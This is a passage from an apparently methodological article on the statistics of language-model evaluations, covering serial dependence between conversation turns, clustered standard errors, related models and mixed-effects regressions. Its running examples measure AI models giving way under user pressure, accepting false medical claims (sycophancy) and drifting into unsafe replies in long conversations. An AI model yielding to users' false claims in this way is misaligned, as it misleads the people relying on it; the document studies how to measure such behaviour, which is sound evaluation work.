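Schessl's worked example has 200 turn pairs, a metric with a lag-1 correlation of 0.8, and a correlation of 0.15 between metric and label. The uncorrected test gives p = 0.034. The rule for a mean reduces the effective sample size to 22 and gives p = 0.51. If the label had a lag-1 correlation of 0.5, the rule for two series would give 86 effective pairs and p = 0.17. If the labels of successive turns were independent, all 200 pairs would count and the uncorrected p = 0.034 would be correct.

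This contradicts Schessl's claim that the uncorrected test would give about 70% false positives for the most strongly correlated metrics if independent random labels replaced the real ones. The rate would be close to 5%, because even if a metric drifts slowly through a conversation, labels assigned by coin flips would not drift with it. Real labels probably come in runs, because manipulation can last for several turns. The test therefore needs some correction, but usually a smaller one than the rule for a mean gives.

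Of the about 30 papers surveyed, 26 made no correction for the dependence. Two dealt with it fully and two partially, by building it into their models, and none used cluster-robust tests for the pooled turns. The paper reports no reanalysis of the surveyed studies, so we don't know how many of their results would change with a correction.

### When correlation helps

Ignoring serial dependence can make results look weaker than they are when the comparison is made within conversations, although Schessl also claims that it always makes them look stronger. Suppose that one model's 50 conversations in the invented evaluation each contain four gentle and four firm prompts, and that the only differences between conversations are stable ones. Subtracting the gentle average from the firm average in each conversation cancels whatever made that conversation easy or hard. The standard error of the difference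 is √(2 × 0.1575/(4 × 50)), or 4.0 percentage points. Treating all 400 replies as independent would give 4.5 points, which is too large. If 25 conversations had only gentle prompts and the other 25 only firm ones, the standard error would be 7.0 points.

Carry-over also makes the order of the prompts matter. If the within-conversation part of the score has φ = 0.5, the standard error is 2.5 points when gentle and firm prompts alternate, but 5.1 when all four gentle prompts come first. Alternating helps because neighbouring turns share much of their noise, and the shared part cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

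Alternating is risky if the treatment carries over. A firm prompt may still influence the model when the next, gentle prompt arrives, and the difference between the two then understates the effect of firmness. The standard error would not reflect this bias. If the lag-1 correlation is negative, high and low scores tend to alternate and cancel out, so the average of a series is more precise than the average of the same number of independent scores.

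### Histories that shift later judgements

*AMEL* provides experimental evidence of carry-over by varying the history and keeping the final question the same. Twelve models answered 63 yes/no questions about whether code was ready to use, comments were appropriate or meals were healthy. They answered each question in a fresh conversation and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgements, which were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed. The histories were prepared in advance and contained correct judgements, so they differ from conversations in which a model reacts to its own mistakes.

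Histories full of "no" and mixed histories each moved the answers 0.33 standard deviations towards "no", while histories full of "yes" moved them 0.20 towards "yes". The headline effect of 0.17 averages these shifts, some of which cancel out, so it understates how much a history can change the answers. The model's most common answer changed in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. The shift was larger for items where the model had been undecided without a history (0.36) than for items where it had always given the same answer (0.15).

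The influence did not fade with distance as the autoregressive model assumes. Fifty earlier judgements had about the same effect as five. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, five negative judgements also had similar effects whether they came at the start of a 50-turn history, at the end or spread throughout. With only 21 code items, this experiment could have missed a moderate difference. But if early turns can influence a whole conversation, carry-over will look like a stable difference in the data, and making conversations longer will add little information.

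The 8,387 scores in *AMEL* are clustered by item and by model. The reduction to about 870 independent scores counts only the item-level ICC of 0.066. The model-level ICC is smaller, at 0.026, but there are 63 items and only 12 models. With a total variance of 1, the variance of the overall mean is approximately

0.066/63 + 0.026/12 + 0.908/8,387 = 0.0010 + 0.0022 + 0.0001 = 0.0033

That is the variance of a mean of about 300 independent scores. Models contribute about twice as much of this variance as items do. Whether to include the models' share depends on the claim. For a claim about the average effect on these 12 models, the reduction to about 870 independent scores is appropriate, because a repetition of the study would use the same models. For a claim about language models in general, the equivalent number is about 300, and the 95% interval for the effect runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.28.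 Even these figures are optimistic, because several of the models come from the same developers.

*AMEL* gives an interval of 0.13 to 0.21 from a bootstrap over items. The item-level ICC implies a wider one, about 0.10 to 0.24, so the two methods differ somewhat even on clustering by item. Neither ICC directly represents the clustering among the twelve scores for one model on one item. These scores all use the same baseline of ten answers, so chance error in the baseline shifts all twelve together. This probably matters little here, because the answers agreed 96.9% of the time across repetitions of the baseline.

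### Designing around carry-over

Evaluators can avoid the problem by giving each conversation a single score. In the invented evaluation, averaging the scores of the 8 replies in each conversation and treating the 50 averages as the data gives the overall rate a standard error of 3.5 points, exactly the same as the calculation from all 400 replies. However, the averages can't show when in a conversation the model gives way or which prompts cause it.

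Scoring whether the model gives way at least once measures something different. With a 30% rate and independent replies, 94% of conversations would score 1. Correlation would lower this somewhat, but it would still be hard to distinguish a bad model from a worse one. A judge can instead rate the whole transcript, as in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues. They tested three policies for handling unsafe drift, including doing nothing, on nine simulated users. This gave 27 conversations of 12 turns, each with one overall rating, so the sample size for comparing the policies is nine matched sets rather than 324 turns.

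In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) used another version of this design to study medical sycophancy, which they define as accepting a user's false claim over the correct medical answer. In their multi-turn condition, a model first answers a question correctly, the user then disputes the answer, and only the second reply counts towards the sycophancy rate. Scoring one reply per conversation avoids dependence between scored replies within a conversation, but conversations about the same question remain correlated. The experiment had 500 questions, each with up to 1,200 conversations across five models. The odds of sycophancy were 16 times higher than average for a question one standard deviation more prone to it, and 5.6 times higher for a model one standard deviation more prone to it. These odds ratios can't be compared directly with the ICC of 0.21 in the invented evaluation,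 because that ICC is on the scale of the yes/no scores.

Resetting the context before every prompt removes carry-over completely. *AMEL* recommends this when a language model acts as a judge, since earlier items should not influence the verdict. Prompts on the same topic may still produce correlated scores. Resetting also changes what the evaluation measures, and the results of Ping and colleagues suggest that the change can be large. When a user made the false claim in the opening message, citing several fabricated sources raised the sycophancy rate from 1.99% to 3.08%. When the user made it after the model had answered, the same kind of evidence lowered the rate from 8.69% to 5.67%. The two conditions aren't perfectly comparable, because the second includes only conversations with a correct first answer. Still, an evaluator who tested only single prompts would have wrongly concluded that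 fabricated evidence raises sycophancy in longer conversations too.

If the prompts do not need a fixed order, the evaluator can randomise it so that the effect of a prompt is not confused with the effect of its position. *AMEL* illustrates the problem with a fixed order. When models judged 21 items in one conversation, with clear "yes" items first and clear "no" items last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. *AMEL* interprets this as self-reinforcing drift, but a model with no memory of earlier items would show a similar rise because the correct answers also changed from "yes" to "no".

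Randomising the order of the prompts averages each prompt's effect over many different histories, but it does not remove carry-over or make the replies independent. The standard error must therefore still treat the conversation as the cluster. With eight prompts, an evaluator can do better by using eight orders chosen so that every prompt appears once in each position and once directly after every other prompt. Drug trials in which each patient takes several treatments in turn use this arrangement, called a Williams design. A Williams design does not suit the invented evaluation if a message such as "please check again" makes sense only after a particular answer.

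Branching holds the history fixed and varies what comes next. The evaluator saves a conversation after, say, the fourth prompt and starts several continuations from that point. Giving some of them a gentle fifth prompt and others a firm one shows the effect of firmness. Drawing several replies to the same fifth prompt shows how much of the variation comes from chance. Repeating this with many saved histories shows how much variation the history adds.

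However, more branches cannot make up for too few histories. If two branches from the same history have a correlation of 0.5, ten branches from each of five histories are equivalent to only 50/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 9 independent conversations. The evaluator also has to choose the branching points without looking at how the model is doing. Petri's rollbacks help find misbehaviour, but the rate of misbehaviour across the resulting branches depends on the auditor's choices as well as on the model.

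## Is the claim about the tested models or about models in general?

The overall rate of 30% in the invented evaluation may describe only the six tested models, or a wider population of language models of which these six are a sample. The estimate is the same either way, but its standard error is three times as large if it describes the wider population.

### The variance of a three-level mean

In the nested layout, the score of a reply is the overall rate plus three deviations: one for the model, one for the conversation and one for the prompt, which includes the luck of the random draw. With M models, C conversations per model and T prompts per conversation, the data contain M model deviations, MC conversation deviations and MCT prompt deviations. Averaging divides the variance at each level by the number of deviations there. If the deviations at different levels are also independent of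 one another, the results add up:

variance of the mean = σ²(model)/M + σ²(conversation)/(MC) + σ²(prompt)/(MCT)

This assumes equal numbers at each level and no carry-over between turns, which would usually increase the last term. The invented evaluation gives:

| Level | Variance component | Number in the data | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.0105 | 6 | 0.00175 |
| Conversation | 0.042 | 300 | 0.00014 |
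| Prompt | 0.1575 | 2,400 | 0.00007 |

The total variance is 0.00196, so the standard error is 4.4 percentage points. About 90% of the variance comes from the first row.

If the claim covers only these six models, a repeat of the study would use the same six models with new conversations. The model deviations would stay the same, so the first term drops out. That leaves a variance of 0.00021 and a standard error of 1.4 points.

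More conversations mainly help with the narrower claim, the one about the six tested models. As conversations are added, the standard error for that claim approaches zero, but the standard error for models in general never falls below √0.00175, or 4.2 percentage points. For models in general, the 2,400 replies give as much precision as 107 independent replies, each from a different randomly chosen model. No number of replies from six models could give more precision than 120 such independent replies.

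For the claim about models in general, the analyst has to estimate the variation between models from only six rates. That leaves 6 − 1 = 5 degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 1.96 to 2.57. The interval is therefore about 11 points on each side, from 19% to 41%, compared with 27% to 33% for the claim about the six tested models. With so few models, the choice of method also matters, as a later section explains.

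The analyst can calculate the wider standard error without any variance components. This takes one rate per model and divides the standard deviation of the six rates (10.8 points if they vary as assumed) by √6.

Even the wider interval covers only the average rate across all models, and a new model's rate could fall outside it. The true rates of individual models have a standard deviation of √0.0105, or about 10 percentage points. Combining this variation with the uncertainty about the average gives a 95% range of roughly 1% to 59% for a new model. An evaluator who writes "language models abandon correct answers 30% of the time" should therefore say whether 30% is the average across models or the rate to expect from each one.

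Comparisons between kinds of model must also include the first term. Suppose three of the six models have open weights, which anyone can download, and three do not. The difference between these two particular groups has a standard error of 2.9 points. For a claim about open and closed models in general, the standard error is 8.8 points with 4 degrees of freedom, so the interval extends about 25 points on each side.

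### A fixed list or a sample

Models can be treated as fixed when the claim is about those particular models. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know that model's rate, and a leaderboard ranks only the models on it. Miller's framework also treats models as fixed, because it assumes an infinite population of questions but no population of models. Lin recommends a similar approach for studies with very few models, such as fewer than five. The results should then describe only the tested models, and any generalisation should be based on items sampled from a defined population of questions.

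*Who Gets Named* shows how much wider an interval can become when the claim is about models in general rather than the tested models. Four models with web search answered questions such as who the best estate agent in a city is, and 25.8% of their 2,400 answers named an individual. The reported 95% interval, 24.1% to 27.6%, treats the answers as independent. Using the effective sample size of 407, which accounts for clustering by prompt, widens it to about 21.5% to 30%. Both intervals apply only to these four models, whose rates were 38.0%, 34.0%, 21.8% and 9.3%. If the four were a random sample of models, their rates would give an interval of about 5% to 46% for the average across models in general.

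The narrower claim is reasonable here, because *Who Gets Named* chose its four providers to span the families of models with web search commercially available in July 2026. When a study covers most of the population, there is less uncertainty about the untested models. If an evaluator draws M models at random from a population of N, the model term is multiplied by 1 − M/N. With six models out of 20, the standard error in the invented evaluation would be 3.8 points instead of 4.4. However, the claim would then be only about those 20 existing models, and developers replace their models often.

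Treating models as random suits a general claim such as "language models give way under pressure". *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does this when it compares models with people, counting each model as one participant. The analysis allows each participant, human or model, a different overall accuracy, which avoids counting a model's many answers as many participants. But it also assumes that models differ from one another about as much as people do, and that they are as unrelated as people in the same experiment.

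Researchers can treat model as a random effect and still learn little about models they didn't test. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well six models remembered where information came from. Its main analysis treated the models as fixed, and a check repeated the analysis with model as a random effect. In that check, a change in the memory condition still divided the odds of one type of error by about six (odds ratio 0.17, 95% interval 0.12 to 0.23). But the paper warns that six models give a very imprecise estimate of the variance between models.

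This check is also limited because it assumes that the memory condition has the same effect on every model, though it lets models differ in how often they make the error. The narrow interval therefore can't show how the effect would vary across new models. To capture that variation, the first term of the formula needs the variance of the effect between models rather than the variance of their average error rates.

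The same check found that differences between models made up 36% of the variance on the log-odds scale. A model one standard deviation more prone to the error than average had about 3.9 times the average model's odds of making it. The corresponding odds ratio in the invented evaluation is about 1.6, so its assumed 5% is modest by comparison. But *AMEL* found that differences between models made up only 2.6% of the variance in shifts in judgement. The share depends on the behaviour, so evaluators can't safely assume it is small.

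The main objection to the random view is that evaluators do not draw models at random. They pick models that are popular, affordable and available, and the formula cannot correct for that selection. *AMEL* treats its 12 models as a random effect but does not extrapolate to model families it did not test. The statistical model does not require this caution, but it seems right. The interval of ±11 points shows the uncertainty that the spread among six models would imply if they were a random sample. It is a useful warning against overly precise general claims, but the true uncertainty may be larger.

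### Related models

Models share training data, developers and sometimes weights, so six models may provide less evidence than six independent ones. Most of the evidence on this comes from studies of whether models make mistakes on the same items, either in capability tests or when judging other models' answers.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same answer. The rate was 42% on the larger leaderboard, compared with 13% for random choices, and 60% on the smaller one, compared with 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, by 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 points on the smaller one. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors,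 even when from different developers.

Two studies express this dependence as an effective sample size, treating the judges of one item as a cluster and their average error correlation as the ICC. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculates it for nine models, from seven families, that classified the logical relation between two sentences. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) calculates it for models that chose the better of two answers. Its main panel had ten judges, made up of five small open-weight models with two prompt styles each.

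| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Open-weight models with two prompt styles (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

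Models from different developers still made correlated errors. On the preference benchmark RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers, close to the 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google. The correlation between frontier and small open-weight models was only 0.07, so a panel that mixed the two provided more independent information than a panel of frontier models alone.

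Kohli concludes from the correlation of 0.39 that no panel of current models can be worth more than about 2.6 independent votes. This is a general claim based on nine listed models. Kohli's intervals come from resampling the items and, as Kohli notes, do not extend to other panels. The mixed panel in the table was worth 3.8 votes, which suggests that the limit applies to panels like Kohli's, not to all current models.

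Some measures of dependence also reflect more than shared mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), and the outcome is the same for all three models, so their errors would be correlated even if their forecasts were unrelated. For example, three forecasters who always answered 50%, 60% and 70% respectively would have perfectly correlated errors.

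*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) has a similar problem. It concludes from the correlation between five models' votes that they gave the equivalent of 1.6 independent evaluations. But the votes of five accurate models would also be correlated, since all five would say "yes" to the relevant packages and "no" to the others.

None of these correlations can simply replace M in the three-level formula. They show whether models fail on the same items, whereas the model term depends on whether related models have similar *average* rates. Two models may fail on the same items and still have very different average rates if one also fails on many others.

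If models from the same developer do have similar average rates, the developer becomes a fourth level. Suppose the six models in the invented evaluation came from three developers, two from each, and differences between developers accounted for half of the variance between models. The model term would become 0.00525/3 + 0.00525/6, and the standard error would rise from 4.4 to 5.3 points. The six models would be equivalent to 6/(1 + 0.5) = 4 independent ones. The loss of degrees of freedom would widen the 95% interval more than the larger standard error would. Three developers leave only two degrees of freedom, so the interval would extend 23 points on each side.

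Evaluators may not know which models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. *LLM DNA* (2025) represents the behaviour of each of 305 models as a list of numbers and builds a family tree from the distances between the lists. The tree places models from the same known family, such as Qwen3 or Llama 3, together. Such a tree could help evaluators find and group related models, but models that behave similarly in general may still differ in how often they misbehave in a particular way.

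No grouping can account for what all current models have in common. If training on internet text makes every model more likely to give way, it affects all six rates equally and adds nothing to the variation between them. This matters only for claims about models trained in some other way, because for those claims today's models together count as one case.

### Versions, checkpoints and training seeds

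A single model can also have several versions. Developers can make many fine-tuned versions of one base model by training it further for particular purposes. They also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different stages of training. They can also repeat the training with a different random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the order of the training data.

Each of these can add a level to the formula, with its own variance divided by its own number of units. Which ones belong depends on the claim. For a claim about one released model, the weights are fixed, so none of them matter. For a claim about a base model, the fine-tuned versions are the sample. These versions can be very similar. Kim and colleagues report 97% agreement on shared errors between a Llama model and a related version that also processes images.

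For a claim about a training method, the sample consists of separate training runs. Suppose the rate of misbehaviour has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across runs of the same method. If we compare one run that uses a new safety method with one that does not, the difference has a standard error of at least √2 × 4 = 5.7 points, however many conversations we sample from each model. Five runs of each would reduce this minimum to 2.5 points.

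Ten checkpoints from one training run are still a sample of one run, so they cannot replace separate runs. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, which makes their rates serially dependent, much like the turns of a conversation. Checkpoints can show how a behaviour develops during that run.

Different seeds probably provide more independent information than checkpoints, but a second seed may still add little. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model that differed only in the seed. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second seed to the panel increased its effective size by only 0.11 judges. A claim about the training method would still require the second seed, because only repeated runs show how much the result depends on chance during training.

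Models accessed through a developer's service can also change while keeping the same name. Lin cites research that found large performance differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. A result reported for "GPT-4" without a version and date could therefore describe either version.

### Comparing listed models

Errors that two models share make their average less precise, but they make the difference between the models more precise. Suppose models A and B answer the same n independent prompts. The difference on prompt i is dᵢ = sᴬᵢ − sᴮᵢ, and the comparison uses the average of these n differences. From the rule for the variance of a difference,

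SE(paired) = √[ (Var(sᴬ) + Var(sᴮ) − 2 Cov(sᴬ, sᴮ)) / n ]

The covariance would be zero if the models answered different prompts, but it is usually positive when they share prompts, because a prompt that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. Subtracting the scores removes this shared difficulty. If each model's scores have variance σ² and the two models' scores have correlation ρ, the difference in mean scores over n prompts has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n, so pairing reduces the variance by a fraction ρ.

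Miller illustrates this with two models whose scores each have variance 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5. He says pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9 (before dividing by n), but his formula gives 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, a reduction of half. His sample-size example also uses 1/9, so it overstates the number of questions needed under these assumptions.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the benefit of pairing on four capability benchmarks. Each benchmark had ten pairwise comparisons among five open-weight models, for 40 in total. For the same power, an unpaired analysis would have needed 1.3 to 5.4 times as many questions as a paired one, with a median of 2.15. That median corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53 between two models' scores on the same questions.

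The invented evaluation cannot use pairing because each model has its own conversations, so the difference between two models has a standard error of √2 × 3.5 = 5.0 points. If the evaluator had used the same 50 scenarios for every model, and the scenario accounted for half of the variance between conversations, that half (0.021) would cancel in the difference. The standard error would then fall to √[2 × (0.021/50 + 0.1575/400)], or 4.0 points. Without shared scenarios, the same precision would take about 76 conversations per model. The standard error would fall further if some individual prompts were also harder for both models.

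In *Who Gets Named*, each of the four models answered each of the 120 prompts five times, so model and prompt were crossed. The design effect of 5.90 is therefore right for the overall rate but wrong for comparisons between models, where it would increase a standard error that should get smaller.

Perplexity Sonar Pro named someone in 34.0% of its answers and GPT-5.6 Sol in 21.8%. If all answers were independent, this difference would be 4.7 standard errors from zero. Dividing by √5.90 would reduce it to 1.9, just below the threshold for significance. *Who Gets Named* instead compares the models within each prompt and combines the results, which gives 5.8. It also shuffles the answers among the models within each prompt 20,000 times, and these shuffles almost never produce differences as large as the observed ones.

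Both tests are weakened by treating the five repeats for the same model and prompt as independent evidence. One model may tend to name people in response to some prompts and another in response to others. Repeats would then resemble one another even after the prompt's general difficulty had cancelled out. For a claim about new prompts, averaging each model's five repeats for each prompt and analysing the 120 differences between two models would be safer. The largest gaps would probably remain significant, but the evidence for the smaller ones would be less certain than it appears from these tests.

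### When the difference is itself clustered

Pairing removes only what affects both models equally. If one model is better at law and the other at physics, the *differences* between their scores will be similar within each subject. Miller's solution is to apply the clustered standard error to the differences:

SE(paired, clustered) = (1/n) × √[ Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄) ]

The sum runs over every pair of questions in the same cluster, including each question paired with itself.

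Kotawala examined this on MMLU-Pro, a capability benchmark with 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. The analysis compared neighbouring models among the top ten on a leaderboard, which gave nine pairs, and calculated the ICC of the differences within subjects. The median ICC was only 0.001. With about 859 questions per subject, even this gives a median design effect of 1.88. For two pairs it was much larger:

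| Pair | Gap | ICC of the differences | Design effect | Questions needed if independent | Questions needed with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth and fifth | 6.6 points | 0.036 | 31.5 | 432 | 13,621 |
| Fifth and sixth | 1.9 points | 0.007 | 6.7 | 5,786 | 39,009 |

The last two columns give the number of questions needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. In both pairs, the gap came mainly from particular subjects. Clustering increased the number of pairs for which the benchmark was too small from four of the nine to six.

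A gap that is too small by this standard can still be statistically significant. The gap between the fourth and fifth models is 6.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.45 points if the questions are independent and 2.5 points with clustering by subject. Even with clustering, the gap is more than two and a half standard errors from zero. The gap between the fifth and sixth models falls from about 4 standard errors to 1.6 with clustering, so it loses significance.

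As with any grouping by subject, these corrections are needed for a claim about academic subjects in general, of which MMLU-Pro's 14 are a small sample, but not for a claim about the benchmark's own mixture of subjects.

Kotawala describes the calculation as a sensitivity analysis and repeats it with other groupings. Splitting each subject in half leaves five of the nine pairs unresolved, while grouping questions into four levels of difficulty leaves all nine unresolved. The second result is hard to interpret because Kotawala measured difficulty from the scores of the same ten models, and the questions were not sampled by these levels.

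## Which mixed-effects model fits which design?

The formulas so far give the standard error of one mean or one difference at a time. A mixed-effects model is a regression that estimates all the rates, differences and variance components of an evaluation together, and it handles unequal numbers of prompts and conversations. But the analyst has to choose its terms, and leaving out a term the design needs can make a standard error far too small or needlessly large.

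The formulas below use the notation of lme4, an R package that fits any number of nested and crossed random effects. The outcome is on the left of a tilde (~), and the terms that may explain it are on the right. Terms outside brackets are fixed effects. A term such as `(1 | conversation)` is a random intercept, which gives each conversation its own shift above or below the average. The regression treats these shifts as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and estimates their variance.

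### Conversations nested in models

If the claim covers only the listed models, each model gets a fixed effect:

score = β(model) + u(conversation) + ε

`score ~ model + (1 | conversation)`

β(model) is the rate of one listed model, and u(conversation) is the shift of one conversation. The remainder, ε, contains the differences between prompts and the luck of the random draw. In the invented evaluation, the variance of u(conversation) is 0.042 and that of ε is 0.1575. Each model's rate has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points and the difference between two models one of 5.0, as before.

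Each conversation needs a unique label. If each model's conversations are numbered 1 to 50, lme4 will treat conversation 7 from one model and conversation 7 from another as the same conversation. Writing `(1 | model:conversation)` prevents this, because the colon makes each combination of model and conversation a separate group.

If the models are a sample, they get a random effect too:

score = μ + u(model) + u(conversation) + ε

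`score ~ 1 + (1 | model) + (1 | conversation)`

Here μ is the average rate across models in general, and its estimate has a standard error of 4.4 points. The regression also estimates each model's own rate, but pulls it towards the average. A model that gave way in 50% of its replies would get an estimate of about 48%, because part of its distance from the average of 30% is probably luck.

A regression that compares kinds of model includes the kind as a fixed effect, as in `score ~ open_weights + (1 | model) + (1 | conversation)`. Without `(1 | model)`, the regression would treat the 150 conversations in each group as independent, even though they come from only three models, and would give a standard error of about 3 points instead of 8.8.

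### Scenarios shared by all models

When every model meets the same scripts, the regression can separate what makes a script hard for everyone from what makes it hard for one model:

score = β(model) + u(scenario) + u(prompt) + u(scenario × model) + ε

`score ~ model + (1 | scenario) + (1 | scenario:prompt) + (1 | scenario:model)`

The scenario term measures how difficult a script is for all models, and the prompt term measures how difficult one message is within that script. The scenario-by-model term captures the variation that does not cancel out when the analyst compares two models. If each model runs every script several times, adding `(1 | conversation)` splits this variation into the model's consistent difficulty with the script and random differences between conversations.

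*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows how much the prompt-level term can matter. It compares six small open models, with accuracies from 23.8% to 29.1%, on 1,497 questions from the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. With a random effect only for subject, the standard error of a difference between models was 1.57 percentage points, close to what it would be if the models had answered different questions. Adding a random effect for each question reduced it to 1.30 points, almost the same as the 1.28 from a paired test.

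Six models make 15 pairs. In the paired tests, 5 pairs differed significantly at the usual 5% level, but only 3 did after a correction for the number of tests. Two of those three also differed significantly in the mixed-effects regression, where the third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the corrected threshold of 0.05/15 = 0.0033. Some correction is necessary because each additional test adds another chance of a false positive. In a simulation with four equally good models, Mandujano Reyes found that six uncorrected tests produced at least one false positive 19% of the time.

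He also claims that his regression reproduces Miller's clustered standard error for the difference between two models. His formula is

`score ~ model + (1 | cluster) + (1 | cluster:question)`

The claim is right for one model's average score if the correlation is the same in all clusters, but it is wrong for the difference between two models' scores. The cluster and question terms are the same for every model, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from another. The remaining differences are independent of one another, even within a cluster, so the regression gives the ordinary paired standard error, not the clustered one.

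When a model's advantage varies from cluster to cluster, the regression needs a further term, `(1 | cluster:model)`. With n questions spread equally over C clusters, the variance of the difference is then

2σ²(cluster × model)/C + 2σ²(ε)/n

Without the extra term, only the second part remains, so the regression would give a standard error of about 0.45 points instead of 2.5 for the fourth and fifth models in Kotawala's comparison.

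Even with the extra term, the match is only approximate, because the regression estimates one cluster-by-model variance for all models. Kotawala found that the clustering of the differences varied widely between pairs, so a single variance would be too large for some pairs and too small for others. Miller's formula avoids this because the analyst applies it to each pair separately.

### Repeats of each prompt

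In the single-prompt layout with repeats, the formula is

score = β(model) + u(prompt) + u(prompt × model) + ε

`score ~ model + (1 | prompt) + (1 | prompt:model)`

The prompt term is the difficulty shared by all models, and the prompt-by-model term is the extra difficulty of a prompt for a particular model. This is the only case in which ε is purely the chance variation between repeats.

Suppose two models answer 100 prompts ten times each, the prompt-by-model variance is 0.03 and the variance between repeats is 0.09. The difference between the models has a standard error of √[2 × (0.03/100 + 0.09/1,000)], or 2.8 points. If the analyst leaves out the prompt-by-model term, the regression treats the combined variance of 0.12 as independent noise, as if each repeat were a new prompt, and gives a standard error of √(2 × 0.12/1,000), or 1.5 points.

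Leaving out random effects for combinations of factors also changes what the residual variance means. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) has random effects for brand, language, provider and prompt but none for their combinations, and warns that its residual variance is therefore not pure noise between repeats.

*IMMBA* (Di Oliveira, Brom and Weigang, 2025) analyses ratings from 0 to 10 of the five models it lists, which classified goods for customs. It attributes a variance of 2.14 to the models and their settings, 0.66 to the prompts and 6.42 to unexplained noise. The same caution applies here, because the noise, which is 70% of the total variance, includes any tendency of particular prompts to suit particular models.

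*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) proposes a fuller regression, with random effects for test items and prompt wordings and fixed effects for models and temperature (a setting that controls how random the replies are). The regression also has random effects for five pairwise combinations, including item by model and wording by model, and a separate term for repeated calls. Models are fixed because evaluators usually choose them deliberately and do not want to generalise to other models.

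### Conditions that vary within models

Suppose each conversation in the invented evaluation contains four gentle and four firm prompts, and the evaluator wants to know how firmness affects models in general. Some models may respond to it more strongly than others. The regression needs a random slope, which gives each model its own effect:

score = μ + u(model) + u(conversation) + [β + w(model)] × firm + ε

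`score ~ firm + (1 + firm | model) + (1 | conversation)`

The variable `firm` is −0.5 for a gentle prompt and +0.5 for a firm one. β is the average effect across models, and w(model) is how much one model's effect differs from that average. lme4 also estimates the correlation between u(model) and w(model), which shows whether models that give way often are also more sensitive to firmness.

If the effect has a standard deviation of 8 points across models, the average effect over six models has a standard error of 3.6 points. Without the random slope, the regression assumes that firmness affects all models equally and gives a standard error of 1.6 points. If firmness had no effect on average, a test using this smaller standard error would find a significant effect about 38% of the time.

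The effect of firmness can also vary between conversations, and the term `(1 + firm | conversation)` models that variation. The regression can include this term only if each conversation contains both gentle and firm prompts. If the evaluator assigns gentle or firm pressure to whole conversations, the regression can have firmness slopes only for models and for any shared scenarios.

With listed models, a fixed effect replaces the random slope for models:

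`score ~ model * firm + (1 + firm | conversation)`

The asterisk gives each model its own fixed effect of firmness. The result describes these models only.

### A worked example with seven models

In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) used a crossed regression with a random slope to study why language models perform worse in some languages. They tested seven open-weight models in up to 63 languages on 15 capability benchmarks, nine for understanding and six for reasoning. Each observation was one model's accuracy on one benchmark in one language, so the data are averages rather than single replies.

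The benchmarks were fixed effects, as were language features such as script. The table gives each random effect's share of the variance.

| What varies | Term | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | (1 \| model) | 66.7% | 12.7% |
| Models from benchmark to benchmark | (1 \| benchmark:model) | 13.6% | 46.3% |
| Models from language to language | (1 \| model:language) | 6.9% | 9.4% |
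| Languages from benchmark to benchmark | (1 \| benchmark:language) | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Languages | (1 \| language) | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Each model's response to word splitting | (0 + fertility \| model) | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Remainder | | 6.3% | 13.8% |

Models that did well on one understanding benchmark tended to do well on the others. On reasoning, the benchmark-by-model interaction accounted for a much larger share of the variance than overall differences between models, so a model's rank depended heavily on the benchmark. Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that a single average score for multilingual reasoning is misleading. If a behavioural evaluation showed the same pattern, models would rank differently from one kind of scenario to another.

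These shares exclude the variation that the fixed effects explain, including differences in difficulty between benchmarks. The language features already account for most of the variation between languages, so the small share for languages does not mean that language matters little. The model shares are uncertain because they are estimated from only seven models.

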